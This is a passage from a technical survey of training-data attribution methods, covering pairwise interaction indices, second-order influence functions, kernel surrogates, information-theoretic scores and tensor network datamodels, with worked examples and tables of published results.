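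The sign of the Shapley interaction index distinguishes copies from necessary units, which individual Shapley values cannot do. The Shapley value is 1/k for each of k copies and also for each of k necessary units, but the interaction index of any two is −1/(k − 1) for copies and +1/(k − 1) for necessary units. If there are two copies of each fact, all six pairs of documents have the same summed Shapley value. Their interaction index is −2/3 when the two documents state the same fact and +1/3 when they state different facts, so a positive index correctly identifies the four pairs that produce the behavior.

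An index is still an average over contexts, while the effect of a removal depends on one context. For two units,

effect of removing i and j = (i's leave-one-out score) + (j's leave-one-out score) − (their second difference with all other data present)

For A1 and A2 this gives 0 + 0 − (−1) = 1, which is correct. Using the average, −1/2, would predict only half the effect.

The Banzhaf version can reuse every training run for every pair. If coin tosses determine the subsets, the estimate combines four averages of v, taken over the subsets with both units, with only i, with only j and with neither. Each average uses a quarter of the runs, whereas each average in a Banzhaf value uses half, so the standard error is about twice as large and the same precision takes about four times as many runs.

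Heidari and colleagues measured these indices on arithmetic problems with two to five operators. They divided the training data into eight groups, two for each number of operators, and trained a model on each of the 256 subsets of these groups. For five-operator problems, the two groups of five-operator data were complementary around the time the model learned the task but redundant by the end of training, with an index of about −0.20. Longer training alone can therefore change two units from complementary to redundant.

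### Sharing the total among units and pairs

The Shapley values already add up to the whole result, so reporting pair indices next to them breaks efficiency. In the running example, the single and pair scores add up to 3/2. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, point out that more than one rule satisfies the four Shapley axioms once they are extended to pairs. Researchers disagree about which further requirement to add.

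The Shapley–Taylor index, which *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) defines through random orders, gives a single unit only what it achieves with no other data. A pair receives its second difference in the context of the units that precede both members, averaged over all orders. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) lists the equivalent sum over subsets, which for pairs is

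(2/n) · sum over all subsets S without i and j of (second difference in S)/C(n − 1, s)

In the running example, B precedes both A1 and A2 in a third of the orders, so that pair receives −1/3.

Tsai and colleagues object that this rule gives too much to the largest groups it scores and too little to smaller ones. They instead choose the single and pair scores whose sums best fit v, using the subset weights that produce the Shapley value. The result, Faith-Shap, is also efficient.

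| Rule | A1, A2, B | A1 with A2 | B with A1, B with A2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | −1/2 | 1/2 each | 3/2 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 1/4, 1/4, 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/2 each | 7/4 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0, 0, 0 | −1/3 | 2/3 each | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 | −1/2 | 1/2 each | 1 |

With both A documents removed, Faith-Shap predicts 1/6, which is closer to the true value of 0 than the 2/3 predicted by the summed Shapley values. Faith-Shap's remaining error comes from the three-document term in v. No predictor made only of single and pair scores can keep every error in the running example below 1/8.

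### Second-order influence functions

Joint effects can also be estimated without retraining, by replacing either of the two linear approximations in a first-order influence function with a nonlinear one. The first approximates how the parameters respond to the data, and the second approximates how the outcome responds to the parameters.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, by Heo, Yun and colleagues, adds curvature to the outcome. Let u_i = H⁻¹·∇ℓ_i(θ̂) be the estimated shift in the parameters when example i is removed, and let δ be the sum of these shifts over a group R. Expanding the outcome f to second order gives

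f(θ̂ + δ) − f(θ̂) ≈ ∇fᵀ·δ + ½·δᵀ·F·δ

where F is the Hessian of f. Because δ is a sum, the second term is also a sum, over all pairs of examples in the group:

½ · sum over i and j in R of u_iᵀ·F·u_j

Suppose f is a test loss that curves upward. If two examples shift the parameters in the same direction, their pair term is positive, and removing both raises the loss by more than the sum of their individual estimates.

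In logistic regression, the gradient for example i is (σ_i − y_i)·x_i, where x_i is the input, y_i the label and σ_i the predicted probability that the label is 1. The pair term is therefore

(σ_i − y_i)(σ_j − y_j) · x_iᵀ·H⁻¹·F·H⁻¹·x_j

The first two factors have the same sign when the labels agree and opposite signs when they differ, so similar examples are redundant if they share a label and complementary if they don't.

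Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, had instead added curvature to the shift in the parameters. Let H_R be the sum of the removed examples' Hessians. The gradient of the remaining loss must be zero at the new minimum, so approximately

(H − H_R)·δ = sum of ∇ℓ_i over R

Solving this to second order gives

δ ≈ (sum of u_i over R) + H⁻¹·H_R·(sum of u_i over R)

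Their own version has extra factors because they use the average loss. The second term of this approach contains a contribution for every pair, as Basu and colleagues note, although Heo and colleagues say that the approach lacks a comparable pairwise structure.

The ridge model with four copies of one observation shows how much the choice can matter. Its outcome is the parameter itself, so F and the correction for a curved outcome are both zero. The correction to the parameter shift helps, but not enough for large groups.

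| Copies removed | Actual effect | First-order estimate, with or without a curved outcome | Estimate with second-order parameter shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.048 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.112 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.192 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.288 |

Because the losses are quadratic, solving the equation for δ exactly would give the right answer in every row, but it would require inverting a different matrix for every group.

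Experiments with neural networks favor treating the outcome as a curved function of the parameters. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, Basu and colleagues found that their second-order correction improved the correlation with retraining by more than 40% in almost every case where they removed over 36% of the data. But for a small neural network, both the first-order and second-order estimates were too low and had no significant correlation with the actual effects. Heo and colleagues suggest that the minimum a network reaches need not change smoothly as the weights of examples change, whereas a test loss is a smooth function of the parameters.

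They compared the methods on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small convolutional network. They chose groups of similar examples, retrained without each group, and measured the rank correlation between estimated and actual changes in test loss. Their estimator had the highest correlation in all six cases, up to 0.67 above the first-order estimate. Adding Basu and colleagues' correction to it made little difference or substantially lowered the correlation. Groups of similar examples are a hard test for additive scores, and the test is relevant to anyone removing duplicates. But a rank correlation does not show whether the predicted effects are the right size, and the ridge table suggests that they may still be much too small.

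### Selecting instruction data with pair terms

The pair term also changes which examples one would select. When one adds examples instead of removing them, the first-order term changes sign but the pair term does not, so the pair term penalizes a candidate that resembles those already chosen. Heo and colleagues used this to select, one at a time, 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples for fine-tuning the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They made a separate selection for each of seven tasks and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

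| Selection method | GSM8K (school mathematics) | HellaSwag (common sense) | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.8 | 56.5 | 63.0 |
| First-order influence | 19.4 | 48.7 | 57.3 |
| LESS (similarity of gradients) | 41.8 | 62.1 | 61.2 |
| RDS+ (similarity of representations) | 58.4 | 52.2 | 61.1 |
| With pair terms | 52.7 | 63.4 | 66.9 |

The method with pair terms beat random selection on all seven tasks and was the best method on five. First-order influence did worse than random selection on six. Since the two methods differ only in the pair term, this is good evidence that redundancy was the main problem with selecting examples by highest individual score. In an experiment with small image classifiers, first-order selection chose images from only a few classes, which also suggests that redundancy was the problem.

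### Predicting from similar subsets

A *kernel surrogate* predicts v(S) from the outcomes of similar training subsets. Zhang and colleagues use the form

v̂(S) = sum over sampled subsets S_m of w_m · exp(−γ·d(S, S_m))

where d(S, S_m) is the number of units that are in one subset but not the other. They fit the weights w_m to the sampled outcomes with a penalty on complexity, and choose γ by cross-validation. Nothing in this form requires a unit to make the same contribution everywhere, so it can represent interactions of any order.

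These predictors also show when their extra flexibility is unnecessary. If third-order effects are small and each unit is included with probability p, a unit's coefficient in a linear datamodel differs from its influence estimate mainly by (p − 1) times the sum of its second derivatives with the other units. The two sets of scores therefore nearly agree if pairs hardly interact.

Zhang and colleagues avoid retraining on every sampled subset by approximating the network's output as linear in its parameters around a starting model. Training on a subset then becomes a small regression on gradients that they compute only once. On four kinds of task, this approximation changed the outputs by 0.4% to 2.4% on average. They then measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual outcomes on random subsets.

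| Task | Linear surrogate | Kernel surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Modular quadratic function | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Sentiment, examples in the prompt | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Coin flips, examples in the prompt | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Robot control by reinforcement learning | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The average relative gain is about 25%, but much of it comes from modular addition, where the standard deviation over five runs was as large as the gain. In the two prompt tasks, the units were examples shown to a fixed model, so those results are about prompting, not training.

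To get one score per item, Zhang and colleagues averaged the surrogate's predictions over sampled subsets containing the item. If every item is included independently with the same probability, this ranks items by the surrogate's weighted Banzhaf values. The top four examples gave a lower loss than the top four from a linear surrogate (0.02 versus 0.05 on coin flips), but the ranking again does not account for which examples duplicate one another.

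### Uncertainty and near-duplicates

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, by Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, scores a group by how much more uncertain a prediction becomes without it. They approximate the trained network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every prediction a variance. The *information loss* from removing a group is then

½ · ln(variance without the group / variance with all the data)

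The ridge model has a simple Bayesian counterpart, in which the variance after k copies is 1/(k + 1). Removing one of four copies gives an information loss of ½·ln(5/4) = 0.11, and removing all four gives ½·ln 5 = 0.80. The four individual losses add up to only 0.45, so the joint score accounts for the copies' ability to substitute for one another.

Finding the group with the highest information loss is a hard search problem, so Tailor and colleagues usually maximize the *information gain* instead, which is the reduction in uncertainty from training on the group alone. They pick examples one at a time and, after each pick, subtract from the query what the chosen examples already explain. A near-duplicate of a chosen example then adds little. This greedy search achieves at least 63% of the highest possible gain.

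The justification for the substitution is weaker than it looks. It rests on a proof that the two criteria agree when the assumed observation noise is very large, but in that limit both reduce to a sum of squared similarities between the query and the individual examples, so neither accounts for redundancy.

The experiments are more persuasive. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the training set included 50 poisoned images per class, each with a small pattern in the corner and a wrong label. For a poisoned test image, the 50 training images ranked highest by information loss included essentially all the responsible ones. The top 50 from an influence function with EK-FAC included only 6% of them, but the top 50 from simple similarity of internal representations included 98.5%, so this task does not require a theory of joint effects.

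Selecting a small training set is a better test of redundancy. A classifier trained on 500 images chosen by information gain reached 35.3% accuracy, compared with 30.8% for random images and 23.2% for images chosen by EK-FAC influence. Requiring equal numbers of images from each class removed much of the influence methods' disadvantage, but they still did worse than information gain.

These scores measure uncertainty without using labels, so a document with a false answer can score as highly as one with the correct answer. They also have no sign, so they can show that a prediction depends on a group, but not whether the group makes the prediction better or worse.

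### Many interactions, few products

Adding interaction terms to a linear datamodel quickly becomes impractical. With 24 units, a predictor with all terms of up to three units has 2,325 coefficients. Heidari and colleagues limit a different kind of complexity, the number of products needed to write v. Their *tensor network datamodels* include one with the form

v̂ = sum over r from 1 to R of the product over all units j of (α_rj + β_rj·z_j)

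where z_j is 1 if unit j is present and 0 otherwise. The smallest R that works is the *rank* of v.

The running example has a three-document term but only rank 2, because

v = b − b·(1 − a1)(1 − a2)

The effect of ten interchangeable copies takes 1,023 terms in the ordinary expansion, but it can be written with only two products, 1 and (1 − z1)(1 − z2)···(1 − z10). If all the units are necessary, one product is enough. Each required fact with several sources doubles the number of products needed, so five such facts need 32.

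A *tensor train* can avoid this growth. It multiplies a chain of small matrices, one per unit, each of which depends on whether its unit is present. In the running example, the chain starts with the pair (1, 1 − a1). A2 multiplies the second number by 1 − a2, and B multiplies the difference between the two numbers by b. The chain never carries more than two numbers, however many facts are required, if the copies of each fact are next to one another. In a bad order, it may have to carry many more.

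### All the scores from one fit

Once such a predictor has been fitted, all the earlier scores follow without further training. For the sum of products, unit i's marginal curve is

g_i(t) = sum over r of β_ri · product over all other units j of (α_rj + β_rj·t)

In the running example, the first product, b, does not contain a1, so A1's entire curve is the second product's contribution, t(1 − t). The leave-one-out score, the Banzhaf value and the Shapley value follow from the curve as before. With 24 units, computing a unit's Shapley value exactly takes only 12 points on its curve. Interaction indices follow in a similar way. Predicting a joint removal requires evaluating v̂ for two subsets.

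These scores are exact for the fitted predictor, not for the real v. On a small task with eight groups, Heidari and colleagues compared them with exact values from all 256 subsets. With 64 observed subsets, the sum of products estimated Shapley values, pair interactions and three-way interactions with lower average errors than the other predictors tested.

### The 24-group experiment

The largest version of Heidari and colleagues' arithmetic task has 24 removable groups and ten types of question. Each type needs two relations, and each relation has three interchangeable groups, so the ideal v for a type has interactions among six groups but only rank 4.

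The researchers fitted each predictor to up to 1,024 random subsets, about 0.006% of all possible subsets, and tested it on 256 others. They also removed from the full data all three groups that taught a relation, then compared the predicted and actual changes in the log probability of the correct answer. All the predictors included the same kind of adjustment for subset size.

| Predictor | Unexplained variation, 512 subsets | Unexplained variation, 1,024 subsets | Joint-removal error | Single-removal error |
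|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset size only | 0.934 | 0.918 | 3.70 | 0.56 |
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 | 1.18 |
| Quadratic | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 | 0.96 |
| Cubic | 0.510 | 0.342 | 3.87 | 1.33 |
| Cubic, selected terms only | 0.635 | 0.271 | 6.29 | 3.14 |
| Kernel | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.10 | 1.01 |
| Sum of products | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 | 0.78 |
| Tensor train | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 | 0.56 |

Both tensor models predicted random subsets better with 512 subsets than any of the other models did with 1,024. With 1,024, the tensor train left 7% of the variation unexplained, compared with 67% for the linear model, and its joint-removal error was roughly half the linear model's.

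**Both cubic models were much more accurate than the linear model on random subsets but much less accurate on joint removals.** On joint removals, they did worse even than the baseline that used only the number of groups present. A likely reason is that the random subsets contained about 12 groups on average, while a joint removal leaves 21. Only about one random subset in 7,000 is that large, so the cubic models had to extrapolate. A developer who chose a predictor by its accuracy on random subsets would have preferred either cubic model to the linear one and made worse predictions about removing a whole source of knowledge.

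The single-removal column is weak evidence for the tensor train, since the baseline did equally well. Removing one group leaves two others that teach the same relation, so the true effect is close to zero.

The tensor train also benefited from the researchers' knowledge of which groups taught which relation, which they used to choose one of the two orders they tried for its chain. The sum of products needs no order and was nearly as accurate on random subsets. But a compact form doesn't guarantee a good fit, since another tensor model, arranged as a tree, left 77% of the variation unexplained.

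Better predictors did not always select better subsets either. In a version with 12 groups, the tensor train was far better than the cubic model at identifying sets of three groups that together covered every relation needed to answer a question. But when the models were used to select subsets of four groups, all of the cubic model's selections covered the required relations, compared with 98% of the tensor train's.

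### Smaller gains in ordinary fine-tuning

In Heidari and colleagues' fine-tuning test with facts about sport and music, the sum of products explained 67% of the variation on new subsets, compared with 58% for the linear model. Averaging several such predictors raised this to 73%. A quadratic model explained 57%, so adding pair terms alone did not help.

The advantage almost disappeared for RoBERTa, an older language model, fine-tuned to classify news articles. With 128 observed subsets, the tensor train's median relative error was 0.16 for Banzhaf values and 0.33 for Shapley values, against 0.17 and 0.36 for the linear model. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values directly, had an error of 0.12. Across all the subset counts tested, polynomial and kernel predictors did better than the tensor models. Someone who needs only Shapley values may therefore have no reason to fit a tensor model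 first.

### Replacing predictions with summed scores

Reducing a fitted predictor to single scores removes the joint effects again. Heidari and colleagues tested this on the arithmetic task with eight groups, using subsets of four. They compared the rank correlation of each model's direct predictions with the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation of its summed Shapley values.

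| Predictor | Direct predictions | Summed Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Quadratic | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Kernel | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Tensor train | 0.70 | 0.36 |

Summing the scores removed most of each nonlinear model's advantage over the linear model. The linear datamodeling score is therefore a fair test of single scores but a poor test of a predictor that represents interactions. With two copies of each fact, even a perfect predictor's summed Shapley values are equal for all pairs, so the correlation on those subsets is undefined.

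### The cost of predicting every subset

Most of these improvements require many training runs and few units. The 24-group experiment used 1,326 subsets for each of three random seeds, or nearly 4,000 training runs of a small transformer, including the runs used for testing. The sport and music experiment took 96 fine-tuning runs for ten groups. The news classifier had only eight groups, but obtaining exact reference values took 4,608 fine-tuning runs. Second-order influence functions and information gain avoid the need for so many runs and can handle individual examples, but they depend on approximations around one trained model.

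Scoring every pair among a thousand documents also takes 499,500 scores, and these still leave out effects that need three documents. Grouping the documents by source makes the number of scores manageable, but the scores then don't show which document within a source was responsible.

A predictor of v also does not divide credit. Even someone who knows v exactly still has to choose a rule for that.
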